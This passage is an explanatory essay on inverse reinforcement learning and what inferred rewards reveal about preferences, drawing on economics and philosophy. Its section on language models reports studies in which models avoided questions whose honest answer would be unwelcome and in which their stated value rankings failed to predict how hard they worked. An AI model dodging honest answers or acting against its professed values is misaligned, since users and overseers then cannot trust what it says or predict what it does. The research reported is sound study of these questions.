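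No such test shows that present bias is a mistake. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership that costs 1, exercise that costs 16 and a later benefit of 30, for someone who discounts hyperbolically. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 from going home. They point out that "best" has no single meaning here, because the person's earlier and later rankings conflict. An observer can estimate from the cake eater's choices how heavily she discounts tomorrow, but to call the discount an error, the observer has to favor her ranking when she orders ahead over her ranking at the counter.

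## How does the description of the choice situation change the answer?

The cake eater's choices conflict only if the observer counts cake at the counter and cake ordered a day ahead as the same option. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argues more generally that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something besides the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

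In one of his examples, a polite dinner guest takes nothing when the fruit basket has one apple left, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her choices conflict if they are described only in terms of fruit, because she picks nothing over an apple and then picks an apple over nothing once there is a second apple. This violates Samuelson's consistency condition and most later ones. The conflict disappears when the description includes the social meaning of her choices, because taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not.

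Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, turn this reply into a formal test. They write a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a set of options with one option the person may not take from it. The guest's norm forbids only taking the apple when the sole alternative is to take nothing. The test is whether she always chooses the best option the norm permits. With one apple left, she is only permitted to take nothing, so her choice reveals nothing about her tastes. When two are left, taking one reveals that she likes having an apple at least as much as going without.

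An observer could also give taking the last apple a lower reward because it is rude. The two accounts make the same predictions for ordinary evenings but differ for a starving guest, who might take the apple despite the lower reward but would not break an absolute rule. Either account can explain too much. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden choices that leaves the person at least one option, so an observer who writes the list afterwards can forbid everything the guest didn't choose. The evidence for the norm has to come from somewhere else, such as what she tells her children about manners.

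In Sen's other example, the options themselves give the chooser information about the situation. A woman accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but she stays at home if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She likes tea as much as before, but the added option has changed her beliefs about his house.

### States and features

IRL researchers face the same decision when they define the states of an MDP. Suppose the guest takes an apple on 88% of evenings when several are left and on 12% of evenings when there is only one, and both kinds of evening are equally common. Under the softmax rule with a scale of 1, the reward an observer infers depends on what the state includes:

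| What the state includes | Reward for taking an apple rather than nothing | Prediction if the host always puts out several |
|---|---|---|
| That there is fruit | 0 | She takes one half the time |
| Whether only one apple is left | 2 with several left, −2 with one | She takes one 88% of the time |
| Every detail of the evening | A separate number for each evening | None |

In the first row, the observer concludes that she doesn't care about apples. The softmax rule treats her apparent inconsistency as noise, so the observer gets no sign that the description is too coarse. In the last row, the state includes the date, the weather and the colour of the tablecloth. Each evening is then a new state with its own reward, so the rewards fit her choices perfectly but give no information about any other evening.

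Researchers usually avoid the second problem by making the reward a weighted sum of a few features. A weight of 2 on having an apple and −4 on taking the last apple would fit the guest's choices from the fruit basket. A weight of −4 on taking the last of anything, in place of the last apple, would fit them equally well and would also predict that she declines the last slice of cake. The observer chooses between these features before seeing her with a cake, and that choice determines which situations count as alike.

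### Coffee one day, tea the next

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) gives the example of drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available at home each day. Her flatmate explains this by saying that she likes the taste of coffee more, but had an important meeting on the second day and thought tea would make her less nervous.

If he lists her options only as "coffee" and "tea", and rules out lapses and changes of taste, he has to conclude that she is indifferent between them. But he knows she would have made the same choices even if she had had to search for the drink she wanted, whereas an indifferent person would have switched. So his list must leave something out, unless her tastes vary from day to day, as in Rust's model.

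By Thoma's standard, the list should include whatever might affect the person's morning choice between coffee and tea. That might include the caffeine, whether she has a meeting, whether the milk is running low and whether she wants to impress a visiting tea drinker. The detail needed depends on which situations the analyst wants to model. A model with only "coffee" and "tea" is enough if the analyst never needs to predict what she drinks before a meeting.

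The philosopher John Broome proposes a different standard, under which two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The two standards give different results for a café customer who always orders whatever is at the top of the menu. Under Thoma's standard, the description includes an item's position on the menu because it affects his choice, so he consistently prefers the top item. Broome's standard leaves position out because the customer has no good reason to care about it, which makes his choices inconsistent.

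The café's owner, who wants to know how much soup to make, should follow Thoma. A friend ordering on the customer's behalf has more reason to follow Broome, because the top item may not be what the customer would enjoy. But the friend then has to judge what it is reasonable to care about, which can't be determined from the customer's orders.

### Rankings that no reward function can express

Once the observer has chosen the states, some preferences don't fit any reward function defined on states and actions. Suppose a woman eats at the canteen on Mondays and Tuesdays, and can have fish or pasta. She wants variety. Fish then pasta is as good to her as pasta then fish, and both are better than having the same dish twice. If the state is just the day of the week, the value V of a plan for the week is Monday's reward plus Tuesday's discounted reward, and so

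V(fish, pasta) + V(pasta, fish) = V(fish, fish) + V(pasta, pasta)

because the same four rewards appear on each side. If both varied plans were better than both repetitive ones, the left side would be larger. No reward function can therefore represent her preference.

The example is a version of one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). They study three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of paths through the states. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no reward function can express. This is compatible with the earlier result that any given policy is optimal under some reward function. A reward function can make fish on Monday and pasta on Tuesday her best plan, but it can't also make the reverse plan best without making the repetitive plans equally good.

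If a diner has fish on Monday and pasta on Tuesday in half the weeks, and the reverse in the other half, an observer will see her choose each dish half the time on each day. The observer will infer that all four rewards, one for each dish on each day, are equal, and predict that she will have the same dish twice in half of all weeks, which she never does. Adding Monday's dish to Tuesday's state solves the problem, because the reward function can then include a penalty for repeating it. But Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on the whole history are hard to learn. With two dishes, ten days of lunches have 1,024 possible histories.

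Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no reward function could express, and the share of such sets tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike. They give a fast algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They also prove that a task may need different reward functions in two environments, with no single function that expresses it in both. This is a problem for anyone who infers a reward function in one environment to predict behaviour in another.

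*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives exact conditions for a reward function to represent a person's preferences between policies. It defines her as preferring one policy to another if, from some time onwards, she always prefers the outcomes of the first. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that her preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about time. The fifth requires, roughly, that putting the same experience before each of two prospects weakens her preference between them by the discount factor, whatever the prospects are.

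These conditions exclude some familiar preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss three kinds:

- **Strict priorities.** A driver may always choose the safer route and consider speed only when two routes are equally safe. A reward function can combine safety and speed only by giving each a fixed weight. However large the weight on safety, a big enough saving in time will outweigh a small enough risk.
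- **Caution.** Someone may prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Whether she should gamble may depend on how much she has already won, which the state usually doesn't include. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward function can apply any of the standard risk-averse utility functions to the totals of all possible paths.
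- **Keeping options open.** The ferry passenger may want to be able to leave the island, even if she rarely does. If the ferry company stops the return trips, the island itself becomes less attractive to her. A reward function that an observer estimated while the ferries were running won't reflect this. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward function can express such a preference in any one environment, but not in all of them.

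Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning algorithms fit a single ordinary reward function, so they will be wrong about people with preferences like these. One alternative is to use several reward functions. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several reward functions can pick out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. For the woman who wants variety, one reward could count fish and another pasta, and a plan would be acceptable only if both counts were above zero.

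### Options that matter even when nobody takes them

The polite guest's choice depended on an apple she left in the basket. An option can also affect how well off someone is without changing what she chooses. In Kőszegi and Rabin's temptation model, for example, a woman eats chocolate if it is on sale but would be happier in a shop that sells only apples.

In an MDP, the presence of chocolate would be part of the state. If nothing she does affects whether there is chocolate, its presence, like the rain in the ferry example, can make all her options worse by the same amount without changing her choices.

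The obvious remedy is to let her choose between a shop that sells only apples and a shop that sells both. In 2001, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a theory of temptation on choices like this. They assume that if she picks the shop with both, she can't be better off with the apple alone. Kőszegi and Rabin object that chocolate is still within her reach while she is choosing a shop. If what bothers her is being able to have chocolate at all, by whatever route, then the experiment never puts her in the situation that would make her happier. Adding a choice between ways of choosing a shop wouldn't help either.

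In Kőszegi and Rabin's most extreme example, someone always chooses cake over a painful early death. Her choices alone can't rule out that she would be best off if death were her only option, though common sense can. Kőszegi and Rabin think economists' usual assumption that satisfaction doesn't depend on the options a person passes up is often as harmless as that common-sense judgment.

The description of the choice situation matters more when other people are affected. As Kőszegi and Rabin point out, a person who always shares may enjoy sharing, or she may share out of guilt and wish she had never had the opportunity. In experiments, most people would rather take $11 and give a stranger $25 than have $10 each. But in a survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people said they would be less satisfied with a settlement that gave the other side more, even when their own share stayed the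 same. Both findings may be right, because people might be happier with $10 each if somebody else imposed it but feel too guilty to take $15 away from a stranger themselves.

### Ranking only what never reverses

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options without explaining why people choose differently in different conditions. They separate the options from the conditions in which a person chooses, such as the time of day or the order of a menu. One option ranks above another only if, in every condition the analyst admits as evidence, the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

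Suppose a canteen customer has a favourite among three snacks, and takes her second choice if it runs out:

| | Ordering a day ahead | At the counter |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Apple | Cake |
| Second choice | Yoghurt | Apple |
| Third choice | Cake | Yoghurt |

She never takes yoghurt when she could have an apple, so the rule ranks the apple above the yoghurt. It doesn't rank cake against either of them, because her preference reverses between the counter and ordering ahead. The canteen can conclude that giving her an apple instead of a yoghurt is an improvement, without deciding whether she is too impatient at the counter or too strict when she orders ahead.

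The rankings also can't form a cycle. If the apple ranked above the yoghurt, the yoghurt above the cake and the cake above the apple, she couldn't choose any of them when all three were available. So the rule can extract a coherent, if partial, ranking from choices that no single utility function fits.

The drawback is that each new condition can remove rankings but never add any. The rule is particularly hard to apply to the behaviour that IRL usually assumes. Under the softmax model, a person chooses every option some of the time, so no option ever ranks above another. The rule cannot rank the two routes even for the driver who takes the river road nineteen times out of twenty. An analyst could relax the rule and require only that she choose one option more often than the other in every condition, but would then have to assume that the rarer choices are errors or passing tastes.

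To rank the cake, the analyst has to exclude one of the conditions. Cake comes last if the counter is excluded and first if the advance orders are. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a condition given evidence that the person misunderstood her options there. This justifies ignoring a choice she made after misreading a label. But she may fully understand the cake at the counter, including how she will feel tomorrow. An analyst who still excludes the counter is judging that her impatience shouldn't count, which is the kind of judgement the rule was meant to avoid.

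The analyst also has to decide what is a condition and what is part of an option. If the number of apples in the basket is a condition, the polite guest's choices conflict, and the rule doesn't rank an apple against nothing. If taking the last apple is a separate option, the rule ranks taking one of several apples above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last one. Kőszegi and Rabin's argument still applies even when a person's choices agree in every condition. Her choices at the canteen can't show whether she would be better off if it didn't sell cake.

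### Being watched and teaching

The polite guest might take the last apple if she were alone in the dining room. Being watched is part of her situation, and it is especially hard to allow for because it may be the same in every observation. An observer who records only people who know they are being recorded has no other choices to compare with theirs, and so cannot estimate the effect of being watched.

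People who know someone is learning from them may choose actions for what they communicate. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in 2016 and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49.

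If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each would be worth 1. The robot learns only that she likes staples more. If it considers every such preference equally likely, it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she knows that the robot is learning, she does better to make one of each. She gives up 0.02 by doing this, but her choice shows that she values the two about equally, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

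The robot can also go wrong by mistaking an ordinary action for teaching. A person who was teaching would make two staples only if 92 staples were worth more to her than 51 of each, so a staple would have to be worth more than 0.55. A robot that wrongly thinks she is teaching will therefore overestimate how much she likes staples. To interpret what she makes, the robot needs to know how she thinks it will use the information.

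In experiments that Mark Ho and colleagues published in 2016, people who were showing someone how to do a task acted differently from people who were just doing it. Standard IRL algorithms learned more from the people who were showing, even though these algorithms treat every action as if the person were just doing the task.

Taking a teacher's behaviour at face value is riskier when it consists of praise. Abel and colleagues cite a finding by James MacGlashan and others that the rewards people give a learner tend to depend on its whole policy, not just its current state. A running coach, for example, may praise a pupil for beating yesterday's time, meaning that she is on the right track. Abel and Ho point out that if improvement earns a reward and getting slower carries no penalty, the best policy is to improve and slip back repeatedly. A program that treated the coach's praise as the pupil's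 reward function would therefore recommend that she alternate slow and fast runs.

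## Does an inferred reward describe dispositions or evaluations?

Suppose an observer knows what the driver believes about the bridge, how she plans and which features of the two roads matter to her choice. The observer infers that the river road is worth at least 10.9 minutes more to her than its travel time would explain. That figure could still summarise which way she drives, measure a tendency that would also appear in other circumstances, or estimate how much better she judges the river road to be. Philosophers of economics disagree in much the same way about what a preference is.

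### Preferences as patterns of choice

On the behavioural reading, the 10.9 minutes is shorthand for the driver's choices. Thoma defends this reading partly because choices are most of the evidence economists have. If a preference is a pattern of choice, they don't need to infer a state of mind from the pattern. Their theory also doesn't depend on current psychology being right, and it covers agents who reach decisions in very different ways. Christopher Clarke, another defender, adds that "preference" is a technical term in economics, and that everyday words like "desire" are too vague to replace it. For instance, it is hard to say what a person's desire for the government to do more about climate change is supposed to cause.

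Thoma also argues against the alternative. To fit the choices of the woman who drinks coffee on most mornings and tea before a meeting, an economist has to give her a ranking of drinks for each kind of morning. But on a quiet morning she pours a coffee because she likes the taste, without thinking about meetings. Thoma concludes that people rarely form the detailed rankings that economists attribute to them, so those rankings can't describe mental states. Reward functions can be far more detailed. The one inferred from Google Maps trips has 360 million parameters, and no traveller has a separate opinion about each.

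One answer is that a mental state doesn't have to be conscious. Something in the woman makes her pour coffee on quiet mornings and would make her pour tea before a meeting. That whole process could be her preference, even if part of it is inactive on most days. Thoma replies that "she chose coffee because she prefers it" would then mean only that something in her led her to choose coffee, so economists might as well leave that explanation out.

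That is fair for a single cup, but a claim about the process is more informative when it has to cover many choices. Suppose an observer sees the woman only on quiet mornings and infers a reward function that always puts coffee first. The function summarises those mornings perfectly, but it is false as a description of what produces her choices, because it rules out the process that would switch her to tea. A behaviourist can say that the pattern includes choices she would make but hasn't yet made, in which case the reward function is wrong on the behavioural reading too. But the observer then needs a reason to expect unseen choices to resemble the recorded ones, and the obvious reason is that the same process will produce them.

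### Can a pattern explain a choice?

Economists often say that people do things because of their preferences. If the driver's preference for the river road is just her habit of choosing it, this explanation is circular, because it treats her choices as their own cause. Many philosophers therefore conclude that preferences must be something other than choices.

Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation doesn't have to name a cause. On the account she recommends, a theory explains facts by unifying them, deriving many of them from a few general patterns. A reward function with weights for minutes and scenery could explain a year of the driver's morning routes in this sense, but the trivial estimate log π could not, because it has a separate number for every choice. This is a good account of what researchers gain from a simple reward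 function, but it doesn't identify what they would have to change to alter the driver's route.

Other defenders have tried to keep the causes behind choices, using the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. On this account, X causes Y if altering X, and nothing else that affects Y, would alter Y. Someone who picks coffee over tea will usually also pick a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea, but the first choice doesn't cause the second, as a behaviourist might claim. If a passing waiter knocks the woman's hand so that she points at the tea, she will still pick the gamble for coffee, because her taste hasn't changed. Changing both choices would require changing whatever lies behind them. Similarly, a police officer who waves the driver onto the bridge on Monday changes Monday's route, but the driver will be back on the river road on Tuesday unless she learns something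 from the trip.

The behaviourist can instead say that circumstances cause choices, and that a preference is a rule linking the two. This works well when the circumstance is a traffic report. But the circumstances must also include what the driver expects, as the case of Sam and the wasabi showed, and expectations are the kind of mental state that behaviourists wanted to do without.

The rule also doesn't explain why some evidence is useful. In *Preferences*, the philosopher Francesco Guala describes two neighbours who both refuse to give money for a Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but thinks nobody else will pay, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony is sorry that there will be no fair, and his regret is a good reason to expect him to contribute if others do. That makes sense if his regret and his choice have a common source, but a behaviourist has no obvious reason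 to treat regret as evidence until someone has seen the two go together.

### Dispositions with many possible causes

Guala thinks that preferences are dispositions that depend on belief, rather than behaviour or states of mind, and that they can have different causes in different agents. Similarly, a wine glass and a biscuit are both fragile even when nobody is dropping them, but for different physical reasons. Guala compares preference with "fitness" in biology, another abstract term that applies to very different organisms.

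The main attraction of this view is that it applies to many kinds of decision-maker. Economists apply the theory of choice to committees as well as to individuals, and no account of human psychology covers both. IRL is applied even more widely, and researchers have fitted much the same equations to a bus manager, a radar and groups of YouTube users. Guala thinks the role of psychology is to explain why people have the preferences they do. His example is prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, in which losses count for more than equal gains. In his view, the theory gives utility functions a new shape and a psychological explanation without changing what a preference is.

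For the driver, the 10.9 minutes would then measure how strongly she is drawn to the river road, given what she believes about the traffic. Unlike a bare pattern, a disposition can explain her choices, because something real in her produces it. That could be enjoyment of the view, fear of bridges or a wish to keep a promise to her father, and the figure doesn't show which. A navigation app designed to please her would need that information, because she might be glad of a tunnel if she is afraid of bridges but not if she likes the view.

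### Estimates of what people judge better

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real mental states, which economists infer from their effects much as physicists infer electrons. They are replying to Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices count as evidence in economics, and that theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent.

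Dietrich and List think this confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also point out that more kinds of evidence become available as instruments improve, and they see no reason to exclude what people say about themselves or measurements of their bodies and brains. Two models of the woman who eats chocolate whenever it is on sale fit everything she does, but one treats her choice as a mistake and the other as a response to torment. Gul and Pesendorfer regard them as one theory in two notations, while a mentalist thinks that at most one is true and that her own account of how she feels might help to show which.

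Dietrich and List call a state a preference if it plays the role of motivating action. Guala objects that this makes mentalism too easy to establish, because it only relabels what economists already believed. Their disagreement makes little difference to someone interpreting an IRL reward, because both hold that something real in the agent produces the choices, and neither requires it to be a judgement.

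Daniel Hausman argues in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* that having a preference requires making a judgement. The economist Koen Decancq explains in *Taking Preferences Seriously* that Hausman defines a preference as a "total comparative evaluation", a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. This can include moral concerns and other people's happiness as well as her own advantage.

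Such rankings fit naturally into an MDP. Hausman distinguishes "distal" preferences, over the properties and consequences of options, from "final" preferences among the options themselves. People form final preferences by combining their distal preferences with their beliefs. If IRL recovers evaluations, the reward function contains the driver's distal preferences, such as how much she cares about travel time and scenery, and her action values are her final preferences between the bridge and the river road this morning.

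Decancq reports that Hausman wants preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, to determine what people choose, and that he lets passions and whims influence preferences. On this account, the smoker must rank the cigarette first after dinner on weekdays and last when she throws the packet away on Sunday. But she thinks smoking is the worst option even as she lights up. A reward function that fits her evening choices could therefore match her preferences in Hausman's sense and still get her evaluative ranking backwards.

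### Rewards that survive a change of circumstances

Transfer to new circumstances is the best evidence that an inferred reward is more than a summary of the recorded behavior. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the imitating policy scored −58.8 after the researchers disabled two of a simulated ant's legs. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which uses a similar test, explains that the disabled ant can't move sideways and has to change its gait to run forward. With a reward inferred by the method in *f-IRL* (2020), the ant learned to prop itself on its two disabled legs and crawl.

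A simulated maze showed the same contrast. The researchers learned a reward from an agent that knew its way to a goal, then moved a wall. Only adversarial IRL with a reward that depended on the agent's position alone consistently led a new agent to the goal. The copied policy and the rewards that depended on actions sent the agent along the old path, which was now blocked.

These results are less secure than they look. *f-IRL* reports that its own runs of adversarial IRL didn't match the published performance. In *oIRL* (2020), adversarial IRL averaged 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, but −11.6 on an ant whose legs were all twice as long. The inferred reward may have included something specific to the ordinary ant's gait, or the reward may have been fine and the training may have failed to find a way to walk on long legs.

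Economists have run a comparable test on people. In the late 1990s the Mexican government began paying poor rural families whose children attended school, starting in randomly chosen villages. In a 2006 study, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a dynamic model of parents' decisions using only data from families who were not receiving the payments. These families had never been offered money for attendance, but a child at school gives up a wage, and those wages varied, so the model could be used to estimate how parents would respond to payments. Its predictions broadly matched the experiment's results.

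A record of how many children went to school before the payments could not have produced that forecast. The parents' decisions must have had causes that stayed much the same after the payments began. However, the success does not identify a single reward function. A payment adds a known amount to the payoff of one action, and equivalent reward functions all give the same prediction for such a change. A change in the transition probabilities, such as fog on the ferry route, would have been a harder test.

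Successful transfer also doesn't show that the cause is an evaluation. The clearest case is the ant, whose demonstrations came from a program that researchers had trained to run forwards. IRL recovered a reward close enough to the training objective to work on a different body. That objective caused the behaviour, but the ant didn't judge running forwards to be better than standing still.

In people, too, behaviour can have stable causes other than judgement. Suppose an observer infers from a year of the smoker's evenings how far she will walk and how much she will pay for a packet of cigarettes. When the corner shop closes, the observer correctly predicts that she will walk to the petrol station. The inferred reward function transfers to the new situation because her craving is unchanged. Similarly, a man brought up never to take the last of anything will follow that rule in every house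 he visits, even if he has never asked himself whether it is a good one.

Transfer rules out the most rigid habits. Someone who knows only a sequence of turns will be stuck when the road closes, like the copied policy in the maze. But a habit can also be tied to a result, such as getting to the river. A person with that habit will look for another route when the road closes, just as someone who judges the river worth reaching would.

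### Language models as a test case

Researchers can ask a large language model the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, then measure what it does in others. Unlike a person, the model won't remember the earlier questions. This makes it easier to check whether its stated rankings match its behaviour, though its answers are also behaviour.

The results depend on what counts as a choice. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) treat the general principles a model endorses as its stated preferences and its decisions in detailed scenarios as its revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a model deciding where to steer an imaginary trolley isn't facing a real choice.

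How well a model's abstract value rankings match its choices also depends on whether it can give neutral answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They measured agreement between the value rankings from the two tasks on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). For one large Llama model, agreement was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers. Part of this rise is expected, because the remaining answers are the ones on which the model is most decided. When neutral answers were also available in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models, because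 they took a side so rarely that few choices were left to rank the values by.

Medical decisions allow a closer comparison with IRL. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models patients' details and asked each for the probability of a disease. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then used the softmax rule to infer each model's penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral.

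Suppose the inferred costs are 1 for a false diagnosis, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring, and the model estimates a 30% chance of disease. Diagnosing it has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, ruling it out costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and deferring costs 0.5, so the model should defer. If the model instead reports costs of 1, 10 and 1, the same calculation gives 0.7, 3 and 1, so it should diagnose the disease. Across the four models, the inferred costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, and the reported costs matched 24% to 60%.

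Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs from the same decisions they were trying to match, which gave the inferred costs an advantage. Some models also deferred so often that a low cost of deferral was bound to fit their decisions well. A better test is whether the costs stay the same when the model's information changes, and they did not. When Yamin and colleagues added the true probability to the prompt, the improvement they predicted from the old costs correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvement. Even repeating the model's own estimate back to it changed the inferred costs substantially and made it more likely to commit to a diagnosis. The costs summarized the original decisions reasonably well, but they did not behave like a stable cause of those decisions.

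A ranking can also be coherent without motivating anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The rankings they inferred predicted 94% of the choices that they had held back. They then set the models writing tasks in the form of a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prompts:

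| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges could tell.

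This result is consistent with the behavioural reading, because choosing between outcomes and writing essays are different circumstances, and a full description of the model's behaviour covers both. But someone who had used the ranking to predict how hard the model would work would have had no warning that the prediction would fail. On the dispositional reading, the model has a narrow disposition to pick certain outcomes when someone offers it a pair, but doesn't tend to work for them.

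The result is most awkward for a mentalist, since on Dietrich and List's account a preference is supposed to motivate action. A mentalist could reply that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. The harmful outcomes did affect the writing, which counts against this reply, but training to avoid harmful requests could have the same effect whether or not a model believes that anyone will receive the money.

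Wang and colleagues did not only ask models to choose between tasks, but also made them carry out the tasks they chose. The paper defines a preference as a disposition to choose. When tedious tasks, such as sorting words, and creative tasks, such as writing metaphors, were similar in length, the 20 models usually chose the shorter of two tasks more often if the work was tedious. The models also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

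The researchers compare this method with experiments that pay people according to their choices. The comparison is imperfect because we already know that people want money, but the experiment is partly meant to find out whether a tedious task burdens a model at all. The models nearly always preferred questions designed to produce the kind of essay they write when free to write anything. Some of that preference may have been for how the questions were written, since the models also favoured well-written questions, and an AI system wrote the preferred questions while the alternatives came from Quora users.

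*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of settings. The researchers gave three models 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, such as dividing money with someone else. Ten of the tests were established, and the researchers designed the other five. The same models also played three games in which individual and group interests conflict. In each setting, the researchers inferred how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. For the games, they also allowed for short-sightedness and random errors.

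All three models weighted their partner's payoff about as much as their own in the tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. Planning does not explain the difference, because models fitted to the tests also underestimated how much the players would take for themselves in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. Still, a model fitted to one game predicted play in the others with some success.

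So the players seem to have had a tendency that was stable across games but absent from the tests. Since the tests were themselves choices, Abels and colleagues found two dispositions, each tied to a kind of situation, rather than models professing one thing and doing another. If a single evaluation of the partner's payoff was behind both, something else must have hidden it in at least one of them. Agreement between the settings wouldn't have proved that such an evaluation existed, because training could produce matching tendencies separately.

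### Evidence for an evaluation in people

An observer studying a person can begin by removing what the person is supposed to value. If the driver takes the river road for the view, she has less reason to take it on dark winter mornings. Psychologists use a similar test on rats that have learned to press a lever for food. They let a rat eat its fill of that food, and if it still presses the lever, they conclude that the pressing has become a habit. This test separates habit from behaviour aimed at a result, but not craving from judgement, because eating enough chocolate also ends a craving for it.

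Judgements respond to argument in a way that cravings don't. The smoker can agree with every argument against smoking and still light up. But suppose a friend points out to the driver that her detour makes her colleague wait in the cold every morning, which she had always known but never weighed. If she changes her route that week, before anyone has complained, then her choice depends on what she considers relevant, as Hausman's account requires.

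What people say, what they regret and what they do to restrain themselves are also evidence. The smoker says that smoking is the worst option, regrets it afterwards and throws away the packet. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that each of these could be explained differently. But a single judgement against smoking explains all three, and also predicts that she might pay for a clinic. This is strong evidence that she has an evaluative ranking, and that the reward function inferred from her evening behaviour is not an estimate of it.

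Thoma's doubt remains for the many choices that people never think about. If an observer asks the driver to rank the two roads, she may make up a ranking on the spot that played no part in her earlier choices. Researchers could test this by asking several hundred commuters what matters to them before a tunnel opens, and inferring reward functions from their existing routes. For some commuters, the answers and the inferred rewards would imply different decisions about the tunnel. If those commuters mostly acted in line with their answers, their judgements would be guiding at least their new choices. If they mostly acted as the inferred rewards predicted, the rewards would describe a stable tendency that their stated judgements did not control.

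## When does an inferred preference show what is good for someone?

If the commuters' answers agree with the rewards inferred from their routes, an observer knows which road each driver judges better. But that road may not be better for her. Many welfare economists define a person's welfare as the satisfaction of her preferences, which rules out this possibility. Daniel Hausman rejects the definition but thinks preferences can still be good evidence of welfare.

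### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve those interests. Decancq explains that Hausman borrows the structure of this view from Plato. Socrates says that the gods love piety because it is holy, and that their love doesn't make it holy. In the same way, a well-informed person who is looking after herself prefers something because it is good for her. An economist can then learn from her preferences without a theory of what welfare is, much as a tourist can find a good restaurant by following the locals.

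The evidence can mislead in three ways:

- **She is misinformed.** Hausman's example of acting on a false belief is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She has only drunk a potion that imitates death, and he could have eloped with her.
- **She judges badly.** The smoker may know how often people relapse after stopping outright and still be sure that she won't. She then prefers stopping outright to using patches, although the patches would serve her better.
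- **She is not aiming at her own good.** In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone wants an ill stranger to recover. The recovery satisfies her preference, but it is hard to see how it makes her own life better.

Economists can try to correct for a person's bad information and bad judgement by asking what she would prefer without them. Hausman thinks no such correction solves the problem posed by her wish for a sick stranger to recover, because she would still want this if she were perfectly informed. Decancq finds this argument hard to assess, since Hausman never defines what it means for something to be good for a person. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* takes the opposing view that a person's welfare consists in satisfying her informed preferences. Anyone who holds that view must either accept that the stranger's recovery benefits her or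 find a principled way to exclude such preferences.

A reward function doesn't show which of its terms concern the person's own life. If the driver takes the river road to keep a promise to her father, the 10.9 minutes measure how much the promise matters to her, but she may gain nothing from keeping it. On Hausman's view, a reward inferred from someone choosing her own lunch for the hundredth time is better evidence of welfare than one inferred from someone choosing a pension once.

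### What would she choose without error?

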